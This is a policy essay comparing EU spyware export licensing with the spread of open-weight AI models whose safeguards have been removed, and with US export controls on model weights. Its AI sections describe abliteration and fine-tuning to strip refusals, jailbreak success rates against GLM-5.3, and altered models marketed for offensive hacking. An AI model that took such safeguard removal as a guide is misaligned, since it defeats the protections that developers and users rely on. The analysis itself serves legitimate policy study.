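When the American rule took effect in 2022, EU governments had already been licensing spyware exports for seven years. The two companies whose sales did most to prompt the controls were in the EU: Hacking Team in Milan, and FinFisher, once part of the Gamma group, in Munich. Licensing should have had its best chance of restraining the spyware trade with these two companies, but Italy gave Hacking Team a very broad licence, and German prosecutors say that FinFisher sold its product without a licence.

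### Hacking Team's licence

In March 2014, before EU law listed Hacking Team's product, Privacy International warned the Italian export authorities in a letter citing Citizen Lab evidence that the product was in use in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the letter asked the ministry to impose a catch-all control on its own initiative.

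The EU listing took effect in January 2015. On 3 April Italy's Ministry of Economic Development gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it sell its spyware in 46 countries without seeking further approval. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among them, along with Canada, Switzerland and Japan. Global licences reduce paperwork when a company makes many similar sales. But the risk of selling spyware depends almost entirely on who the customer is, and this licence did not require officials to review each customer.

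Hacking Team's files leaked three months later. They included more than a million emails and confirmed much of what outsiders had inferred from infected devices.

Italy left the licence in place for about nine more months. The ministry revoked it in spring 2016, citing "changed political circumstances" in several of the company's markets, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. The ministry named no country. Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, had been tortured and killed in Cairo earlier that year, and Italy's relations with Egypt had deteriorated sharply. The timing fits the killing better than the leak, which IBTimes UK's *Italy's Hacking Team loses license to sell abroad* suggested could be behind the decision.

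Hacking Team could still apply to sell to individual countries. Its spokesman, Eric Rabe, said it "expects to be given approvals for sales to outside the EU" (*Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed*, 2016).

Entry 4.D.4 plainly covered Hacking Team's console, and the company applied for a licence as the law required, so the wording of the controls was not the problem. Italy approved sales to Egypt a year after receiving evidence that the software was already in use there. But the licence gave the government a way to stop those sales later without proving in court that the spyware had harmed anyone.

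### FinFisher and the Turkish contract

Germany was much stricter. In June 2019 its government confirmed that it had licensed no exports of intrusion software since the requirement began, according to *Illegal Spyware Exports*, an account by the Society for Civil Liberties (GFF), a German legal campaign group. New versions of FinSpy still kept appearing abroad.

A copy of FinFisher's spyware appeared in Turkey in the summer of 2017, on a website that imitated the opposition's campaign site. The fake site presented it as an app for people taking part in anti-government demonstrations. Analysts who examined the samples concluded that FinFisher had produced this version after the licence requirement began. The date mattered because an older copy might have left Germany before a licence was required.

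GFF, Reporters Without Borders, the news site netzpolitik.org and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) filed a criminal complaint in July 2019. Investigators searched offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020, and prosecutors later seized the companies' accounts. ECCHR says FinFisher then had to stop doing business, and the company filed for insolvency in March 2022. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four of its former executives with deliberately breaking the licensing rules.

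WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023) gives the prosecutors' account. They said the licence requirement "posed an existential threat" to the group, many of whose customers were outside the EU and its close allies. At the end of January 2015, weeks after the requirement took effect, the group signed a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey with software, hardware, support and training. The contract named a Bulgarian company as the seller and a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara as the buyer. Prosecutors say that no such directorate existed, that the real customer was the Turkish secret service, and that managers in Munich ran the whole transaction.

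According to Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023), one of those managers was responsible for export control. Development continued under a manager in Munich, with help from programmers in Romania. Duane Morris' *Germany* (2023) reports that the investigators also needed cooperation from Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia and Bulgaria.

Bulgaria applies the same EU regulation as Germany, so routing the contract through a Bulgarian company did not remove the need for a licence. If the charges are right, the routing was meant to hide who was selling and who was buying.

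GFF and ECCHR report no trial, verdict or other step in the case after the charges. But FinFisher had closed before anyone was charged, and prosecutors could investigate it because breaching the licence requirement was an offence.

A French case shows why that is useful. In 2021 a Paris court indicted four executives of the surveillance company Amesys for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reports that the cases are ongoing and that the executives deny the charges. To convict them, prosecutors have to connect the product with the abuse, and Bromley found that this is extremely difficult to do. Prosecutors in the Munich case need only show that the executives there knowingly exported the software without a licence.

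Still, four private organisations started the case with a sample of the spyware, two years after it had appeared in Turkey. ECCHR's legal director, Miriam Saage-Maaß, said in *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023) that companies like FinFisher had until then exported "almost without restraint". The strict licensing policy had little effect on FinFisher because the company apparently did not apply for licences.

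### Companies beyond the controls

FinFisher's managers were within reach of the German police, but NSO Group is based in Herzliya, Israel. Its Pegasus spyware can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Israel is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. It classifies Pegasus as a weapon and licenses its export, but Korzak writes that Israel's controls on intrusion software are less strict than those Wassenaar members agreed in 2013. A government that couldn't buy spyware from companies in Munich or Milan could therefore try NSO.

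NSO also has an affiliate in the EU, Circles, which exports from Bulgaria and reportedly merged with NSO in 2014. Security researchers say its product uses weaknesses in the international phone network to track people and intercept their calls. Bulgarian records show that Circles holds export licences running from 2023 to 2028, according to Human Rights Watch. A group with companies in two countries can sell under two licensing systems, and neither authority necessarily sees all of its business.

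Korzak warns that companies can easily avoid licensing by moving offices and operations, which some observers call "jurisdictional arbitrage". There is less evidence that companies have moved because of the 2013 controls. Even Vupen's founders, who closed their French company and started again in the United States, may have had other reasons for moving. First Wap, a phone-tracking company run by executives based in Germany and Austria, is registered in Indonesia, where export rules are looser, but it was there before 1999, so the 2013 controls can't be the reason. Companies that never had to move may be a bigger problem than companies that relocate to avoid licensing.

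People targeted with Pegasus have also struggled to sue NSO in foreign courts. Hanan Elatr, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, sued the company in Virginia in 2023. According to Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker*, the court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction over NSO, and her appeal failed in May 2025.

In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an investigation by a group of news organisations, reported that several EU member states had used NSO's products. European export controls did not apply to these purchases, because the governments were importing the spyware from Israel. The European Parliament's committee of inquiry, PEGA, concluded in 2023 that several member states had used Pegasus in violation of EU law. When licensing exports, these same governments were responsible for judging whether foreign police forces could be trusted with European spyware.

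### The 2021 regulation

The EU had meanwhile rewritten its export law. Its Dual-Use Regulation, in force since September 2021, defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance" of people by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. The definition covers items on the control list and can also cover unlisted ones.

Article 5 is a catch-all control for cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU's control list. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority tells it that an item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter's own checks find such a risk, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. In 2024 the European Commission published guidelines with warning signs and examples of unlisted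 products that the article might cover, including facial recognition and location trackers.

Article 5 could cover new products during the years it can take to list them. But it relies on exporters to volunteer information that may lose them the sale. Human Rights Watch points out that the guidelines do not oblige companies to look for the warning signs, although the German authority tells exporters that "passivity does not protect". Exporters who set out to deceive the authorities, like the people who allegedly made up a Turkish customs directorate, seem unlikely to report themselves.

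The definition may also leave out some powerful tools. MSAB, a Swedish company, makes devices that get past a phone's lock and copy its contents. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the definition because they are not specially designed for *covert* surveillance. Police usually have the phone in hand when they use one, so the owner may well know that the phone is being searched.

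Governments must also take human rights into account for every licence application. The regulation refers them to a common EU position on arms exports, which requires refusal where there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use the equipment for internal repression. The regulation itself only requires governments to consider that risk, a duty Human Rights Watch argues is too weak.

Poland's exports to Rwanda support that criticism. In 2023 Poland licensed telecommunications interception systems for Rwanda, whose authorities have used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined the risk of misuse and found none. Bulgaria licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022, after researchers had documented surveillance of journalists there. Human Rights Watch could not identify the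 sellers or show that anyone had misused these systems. Both buyers, however, were governments with long records of abuse.

### Applications, approvals and refusals

In 2024 member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). Of these, 233 were for systems that intercept phone network traffic and 46 were for software that monitors communications. Only 18 were for intrusion software, the category that had led to the dispute with researchers.

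The table adds the previous year's decisions and the 2017 count that Amnesty International cited.

| Year | Approved | Refused | Refusals as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 285 | 34 | 11% |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

The fall in refusals is hard to interpret, although it looks bad for human rights. The newer reports cover more types of item than the older ones, which covered only three. Exporters may also have learned which applications would be refused and stopped submitting them.

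Nobody outside government can tell how many of the 18 applications for intrusion software succeeded, or where the products went, because the Commission publishes items and destinations separately and combines all the decisions into one EU total. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that fuller figures could reveal who they are. Human Rights Watch also asked all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission. Seven supplied it, but France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, did not.

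The European Commission began an overall evaluation of the regulation in June 2026 and planned a public consultation for July, according to its *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). It has not yet published any findings.

### What licensing achieved

Korzak argues that spyware has made export licensing harder because officials used to weigh trade mainly against security, and now have to consider cyber defence and human rights as well. For example, Italy licensed Hacking Team's sales to Egypt in 2015 despite evidence about human rights there. It reversed that decision a year later, apparently because of a diplomatic crisis with Egypt.

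She also describes the Wassenaar controls as a contentious tool that held up international action for years. That is true of the United States, but in Europe people argued mostly about how strong the human rights rules should be. The European controls may have caused less friction partly because authorities turned down only 13 applications a year, which gave exporters few reasons to complain.

Her strongest point is that the controls cover a small part of the surveillance market, do not bind non-members and leave each decision to national officials. The last of these limits may matter most. Italy allowed sales to 46 countries in the same year that Germany allowed none, though both were applying the same EU law.

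On a more favourable reading of this record, each refusal may have kept a surveillance system away from an abusive police force, at least until the force found another supplier. A government can also attach conditions to a licence, such as limits on who may use the product, and withdraw the licence if the buyer breaks them. However, the Commission's figures do not cover such conditions, so it is impossible to know whether they work.

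FinFisher is the best evidence for the favourable view, because the licence requirement made an otherwise ordinary sale a crime and the investigation put the company out of business. Such cases may be rare. Member states imposed 144 penalties for export control offences in 2024, but that figure covers all dual-use items, and the Commission does not say how many involved surveillance.

On balance, the controls gave European governments real power over the spyware companies in their territory, but the governments mostly used it to approve sales.

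### Measures against named companies

The United States later turned to measures that target particular companies and people. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone sending a listed company items covered by US export rules, including many American-made computers and programs, needs a licence. The listing restricts what NSO can buy, whereas the Wassenaar controls restrict what a spyware company can sell. It therefore applies to NSO, an Israeli company, whatever Israel decides about exporting Pegasus.

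Korzak lists several other measures. The US Treasury has imposed financial sanctions on spyware companies, which generally cut them off from American banks and businesses. The State Department can refuse visas to people involved in the trade. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on how states should buy, sell and use commercial hacking tools. The process is voluntary, but it addresses governments as customers, including those that buy from companies in their own country, where export licensing doesn't apply.

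None of the American measures needs a technical definition of intrusion software. The tester in Denver can share her tools and explain her exploits without worrying about a blacklist, as long as she doesn't deal with anyone on it. But a government can name a company only after someone has found out what it is selling and to whom, and by then the spyware may have been in use for years. A blacklisted company can also try to carry on under a new name.

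## How models without safeguards are distributed today

Most people who publish AI models with the safeguards removed identify themselves only by an account name, and they give the files away. A spyware company, by contrast, has offices, contracts and paying customers, which leave records that investigators can follow. Researchers have counted these AI models and the accounts that publish them, but they know much less about who downloads the models or why.

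### Who makes the copies

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face, the main host for open-weight models, for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (online folders for publishing models), which belonged to 1,303 accounts and had 43.1 million recorded downloads. For comparison, Hugging Face held more than two million models at the time, and one popular unmodified model had 38.4 million downloads.

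Five accounts supplied 60.6 percent of the downloads, and twenty supplied 85.8 percent. The busiest account had published 1,593 repositories. Most of the large accounts seem to belong to individuals or small groups, and it is often impossible to find out their real names. Several of these accounts specialise in compressing models, including other people's, to run on cheaper machines, so the account that publishes a copy may not be the one that removed the safeguards.

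If regulators restricted the twenty dominant accounts, other people could do the same work, because those accounts dominate through convenience. Removing a model's refusals used to take a specialist at a leading AI company, the head of a security firm says in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026. Automated tools can now do it in minutes on a laptop costing about $400. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of models without safeguards in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a third of those they had identified on Hugging Face were also on five other hosts.

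Most of the copies are small enough to run on a home computer. The most common size in Sokhansanj's survey was about 8 billion weights, which take up roughly 16 gigabytes and fit on a mid-range graphics card. More than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may add to the count with every new session by downloading it again, but the host can't count copies that people share privately. Hugging Face doesn't publish figures for individual users, and people can often download altered copies without logging in, even when the original developer requires a login.

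### Why the counts disagree

The number of models without safeguards depends heavily on how people count them. Stokel-Walker (2026) gives a more recent figure in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer.

| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 study | Models without safeguards, inferred mainly from how people made them | 11,598 |
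| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching any of 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

The number of these models almost certainly didn't fall over this period, when removing safeguards became much easier. The totals appear to shrink in this order because the two later counts used fewer labels. NPR compared its total with about 600 in 2024, a tenfold rise, but "abliterated" refers to one method of removing refusals, so part of the rise may come from people switching from older methods.

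Counting models by label includes some that don't belong. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", and a model built for interactive fiction may still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Sokhansanj also kept ambiguous cases to avoid losing models with vague descriptions. One altered model can also be counted many times, because each compressed version may have its own repository.

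The same method misses any model whose publisher doesn't disclose that it lacks safeguards. Lin and colleagues tried to find such models by mapping how 17,104 models and their training datasets were derived from one another. They started with 1,218 models already labelled as lacking safeguards and trained a program to predict which of the rest lacked them too. For example, if a model's description doesn't mention safeguards but lists a collection of harmful text among its training data, the program can predict that the model will produce such text.

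They then tested a random sample of 84 of the identified models and found that all 84 lacked safeguards. This suggests that fewer than about 4 percent of the identified models were included by mistake, though it doesn't show how many models the program missed. Their definition is a bigger problem, because it covers any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The most popular model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is a base model that its developer published without moderation. A rule using this definition would therefore cover base models that many ordinary developers build on, unless it applied only to models whose safeguards had been removed.

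### Willingness and ability

Sokhansanj also put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and to five models that still had their original safeguards. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the others with 19.2 percent. For harmful instructions, such as scripts for fraud, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent.

The test compared altered models with unaltered ones rather than testing the same 20 models before and after alteration, so some of the gap could reflect which models were in each group. One of the five unaltered models complied with 39 percent of the requests. But a gap of 60 points is too large for the choice of models to explain most of it. Another AI model graded the answers, and when Sokhansanj checked 300 of them by hand, he disagreed with it only once about whether a model had complied.

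A more serious limitation is the broad definition of "unsafe". Sokhansanj wrote some of the requests to test Chinese and European regulations, including China's rules on social stability. Answering a political question forbidden in China made a model count as more compliant, just as helping a fraudster did. Partial answers also counted, and the grading did not check whether a model's instructions would work.

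Removing a model's refusals doesn't add to its knowledge. An altered model will answer a question about explosives, but the answer may be wrong. Sokhansanj found that some altered models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as models with 70 billion. A small model can therefore comply with every request even if it has little knowledge to draw on.

Removing safeguards can also make a model worse, because the weights that produce refusals also help with other tasks. The altered models in Sokhansanj's test gave nonsensical answers 2.6 percent of the time and returned errors another 0.6 percent of the time, while the unaltered models returned no errors. Sokhansanj concludes that the alterations reduced performance only slightly. That may be right, but all 50 requests were unsafe, so the test provides little evidence of how well the altered models write software or do other ordinary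 work.

The original developer decides most of what a model can do. Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to work on safety controls because it thought the model was so capable.

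Several groups have since tested GLM-5.3. A study by the AI company Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model could build complete exploits without human help. In the main test, which used known flaws in web browsers, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its rival is careless, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 highly, calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

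AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a similar gap with slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

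GLM-5.3's original safeguards seem to have been weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, but the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Outsiders can't alter the weights of Anthropic's models, so at least some of these attacks presumably worked on GLM-5.3 without changing its weights. If so, an altered copy is more convenient, but an attacker could already do much the same with the original.

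There are thousands of altered copies, but their number is a poor measure of danger. Most are small models for home use, and only a few are derived from a model that can carry out a serious attack.

A developer can also withhold dangerous knowledge by filtering it out of the training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that filtering out material on a whole field of science can work fairly well and makes the model harder to adapt for harmful uses later. They are less sure about hacking, where the harmful and useful skills overlap. Someone can also train a published model further on attack material, which, unlike removing refusals, adds to its abilities.

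### What people use them for

A model running on someone's own computer sends nothing back to its developer, so researchers have to look elsewhere for evidence of its use. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI products and found 52 web applications built on models without safeguards. They found another 229 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and 32 listings on three underground forums.

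The applications mostly offered erotic role-play, storytelling and unrestricted chat, though some offered help with hacking or writing malicious code. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. The study counts sexual role-play and storytelling among its four "cybercriminal activities", but adults who write erotic fiction with a chatbot usually break no law. Some of the role-play did involve child sexual abuse, which is a crime in many countries even as text. The 32 forum listings are better evidence of criminal interest, though the number is small. Experienced forum members also taught newcomers how to build cheap versions of criminal chatbots.

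Other evidence is anecdotal. Michigan Public describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out how much explosive would destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a tool for removing safeguards to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Neither case shows that an attack or a fraud followed.

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and attackers rarely announce which software they used.

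The legitimate uses are also hard to observe. The most common claim is that defenders need models that don't refuse, for security testing and for red-teaming, which means imitating an attacker to find weaknesses. There is good evidence that refusals frustrate users. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that many customers complained when an Anthropic model released in June refused harmless requests about security and biology. There is much less evidence that defenders have solved this problem by using altered open models. The people who describe such work in the press mostly sell security services or the models themselves, and they don't name a hospital or bank that is safer as a result.

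Capable models can help defenders. Fasano and colleagues write that selected organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Anthropic chose those organisations and kept the weights, so their success doesn't show whether defenders need a public model without refusals.

Research on refusal is the best-documented use. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. That finding became the scientific basis for one of the main methods of removing safeguards and helps explain why they are so fragile. Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn" about the altered models. Sokhansanj and Lin's team each studied how altered models behave, using copies that other people had published.

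A researcher suggested to NPR that police forces might use such models to simulate a terrorist attack, but did not report that any had done so. People who build content moderation systems need examples of harmful text to train their filters, and a model that refuses to write any is little use to them. The closest documented example is a test set of questions and answers that Lin and colleagues generated with models lacking safeguards. It shows that the idea is practical, but not how often moderators use such models this way.

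Some people download these models because they object to the refusals. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which "creates a stifling intellectual climate". People in any line of work can hold that view, and it probably accounts for many more downloads than security testing does.

### What Hugging Face removed and what it left

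Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Lin and colleagues treat publishing any model without safeguards as a breach of the policy. Stokel-Walker reads it more narrowly, because someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for an attack. The narrower reading fits the prohibition better, since the prohibition depends on what the model is designed to do.

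A model "without limits" answers whatever people ask, whether they want help with a crime, a novel or a tax return. Its maker may have had no particular use in mind. The developer of the removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". The maker of a model "made for attack" may have trained it on attack material, which can change what the model is able to do. Or the maker may only advertise it to people who want to break into computers, which affects who is likely to download it but not what it can do.

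In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same account continued to offer another altered version whose name did not advertise that use. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and in the maker's tests it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. If the two versions differed mainly in their names, much the same model remained available after the removal.

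But the name can't be the whole explanation. Stokel-Walker found other models still on the site in November that openly advertised offensive use. The makers of one said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Lin and colleagues write that the company acts only when users report a model, so perhaps users had reported only the one it removed. It may also have judged each model on details that outsiders can't see.

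Anderson's idea of using a product's marketing to separate spyware from testing tools works less well for models without safeguards. A spyware company has to tell governments what it is selling, but someone who gives a model away can drop the word "offensive" from its description and lose very little.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between that and handing finished copies to everyone. His argument seems right for people with little skill or patience. It is less persuasive for a group capable of planning a serious attack, and automated tools are making safeguards easier to remove.

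### Access for sale

The largest open models need more computing power than most people have at home, which used to limit who could run an altered version. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked a major service that sells access to hosted models and found that only one of the 529 on offer was uncensored.

A start-up in Palo Alto, founded in 2025, has since made a business of this. On 31 August 2026 the company launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, which it runs on its own servers. Customers can use the model through a web browser or connect their own software to it, according to SC Media. They don't need a powerful computer, and they never receive the weights.

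The company advertises the model for offensive security work that other models refuse to do. One of its founders argues that defenders have to imitate criminals to "move as fast as possible". The company also says that the original model's reasoning and coding skills carry over unchanged, which is a strong claim because altering a model can damage it. It has kept a few limits. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

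In a follow-up article in October, Wright reported that the company had launched a cheaper model for "product owners and defenders", based on one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The technology site TechCrunch had already found that the service would write code to steal saved passwords and would give advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. The company may well have honest customers, but dishonest ones would find those answers just as useful.

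Because the start-up runs the model itself, it could screen its customers and watch for signs of an attack. But it advertises that it keeps no record of customers' prompts or the model's answers, which appeals both to banks testing their own defences and to criminals planning to attack them. No federal rule required it to keep these records, and a voluntary US safety check announced in August exempted open models.

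Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. The company he was criticizing has an address, a product and paying customers, so it would be much easier to regulate than the anonymous accounts that give model files away.

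## US export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

The United States has twice applied export controls to AI models themselves. In January 2025 BIS wrote a general rule for the weights of the most powerful models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter about two models made by one company. Both measures targeted closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and neither restricted models that anyone could download.

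### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, mostly concerns the chips that companies use to train AI, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the US control list. BIS reasoned that other parts of a model, such as its basic design, are often public or fairly easy to work out, whereas the weights of an advanced model take months of training on thousands of chips. As another reason for controlling the weights of closed models, it noted that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards more easily. It exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

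Entry 4E091 covers models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, meaning individual calculations. BIS chose this measure because models generally become more capable as developers put more calculation into training them, and it promised to consider better measures if any appeared. The count includes later training as well as the first round. For a simple model, BIS's method comes to:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of training data

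Training uses six operations per weight for each piece of data, with two to process the data and four to work out how to adjust the weight. A hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, would therefore need 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was roughly double what developers had used for the most advanced models of the time, so the entry was written to cover future models.

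A developer who relied heavily on training data generated by an unpublished model had to count that model's training toward the threshold too. Otherwise a company could have trained a very large model in secret and used its output to train a smaller one that stayed under the threshold.

Companies would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allies and partners, such as France, Japan and Taiwan, if they kept the weights in secure facilities outside China and other countries under an arms embargo. It would normally have refused licences for recipients headquartered elsewhere. BIS justified this policy by warning that, after a single leak, a terrorist group might keep the model's full abilities permanently and further copying would be hard to stop.

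The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet as long as its weights stayed on the developer's servers. BIS wanted foreign customers to keep benefiting from American models without being able to copy them.

### Why BIS exempted published weights

BIS applied the publication exclusion to model weights and also gave reasons specific to AI. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It had also decided that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". As examples of who benefits, it cited small research groups that study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies that build translation tools, and governments that want to examine the risks for themselves.

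Two of these reasons depended on the state of the technology in January 2025. Open models still trail closed ones, but by mid-2026 the gap in hacking ability had shrunk to a few months. BIS had promised to keep monitoring the risks of open models and to consider action if those risks grew.

The exemption also limited the control on closed models. Under 4E091, a closed model needed no licence if it was trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirms that this applied even to models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS reasoned that nobody would need to steal a closed model when a better one was freely available. This was sensible, but the exemption meant that a developer in Beijing could have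 loosened US controls by publishing a good enough model.

BIS claimed authority over foreign models trained on chips made with American technology, which could have included Chinese models. But it exempted published weights, whatever country they came from.

A company that wanted to share controlled weights privately with a university in India would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused. But the company could have posted the same weights on a public website without a licence, and the university could have downloaded them there. BIS evidently intended this, since the security conditions for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempt "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

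### A safeguard-removed copy under entry 4E091

Suppose the developer of the invented model publishes its 70 billion weights. Someone with a Hugging Face account then trains the model on another five million fragments of text so that it stops refusing requests, and posts the altered copy.

The original and the copy both fall outside 4E091 because they have been published. The copy would stay outside even if its maker kept it private, because the entry also exempted models derived from published weights unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of a larger training total, whichever was higher. BIS did not make clear which total it meant, and its introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵ where the entry has 2.5 × 10²⁵, but neither uncertainty affects this case. By BIS's formula, removing the refusals took 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 12-millionth of the limit.

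Some makers of altered models require users to accept conditions before downloading them, which might raise doubts about whether those models count as "published". 4E091 would not have controlled them either way, because its exemption for lightly altered models would have applied. The Palo Alto start-up that sells access to an altered GLM-5.3 would also have been outside the control, because it started from published weights and its customers never receive the altered ones.

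| What the developer does | Licence needed under 4E091? |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights of a closed model, above the threshold and stronger than any published model, to a company based in India | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse |
| Lets the Indian company use that model over the internet | No |
| Publishes the weights of the same model | No |
| Removes the refusals from a published model and posts the copy | No |
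| Removes the refusals from a published model and sends the copy privately to a customer abroad | No |

BIS could not have solved this problem by lowering the threshold. The threshold measured the computation used to train a model, which is almost the same for a model that refuses to help with an attack and for a copy that helps because its safeguards have been removed.

### A rule that nobody enforced

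Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites burdensome requirements on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries given "second-tier status". The second objection best fits the rule's limits on chip exports, and the announcement does not mention model weights. Because enforcement never began, nobody learned whether the rule's control on closed weights would have worked in practice.

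The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also decided that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress.

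The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the chip controls in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, describes this as the formal repeal of the January 2025 rule, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) also reports that it reverses the earlier rule. A full repeal would also remove 4E091, the control on model weights. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a measure on chips and servers and does not mention weights.

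### The letter of June 2026

By then the department had also controlled two models by a much quicker method, the "is-informed letter". BIS can use such a letter to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

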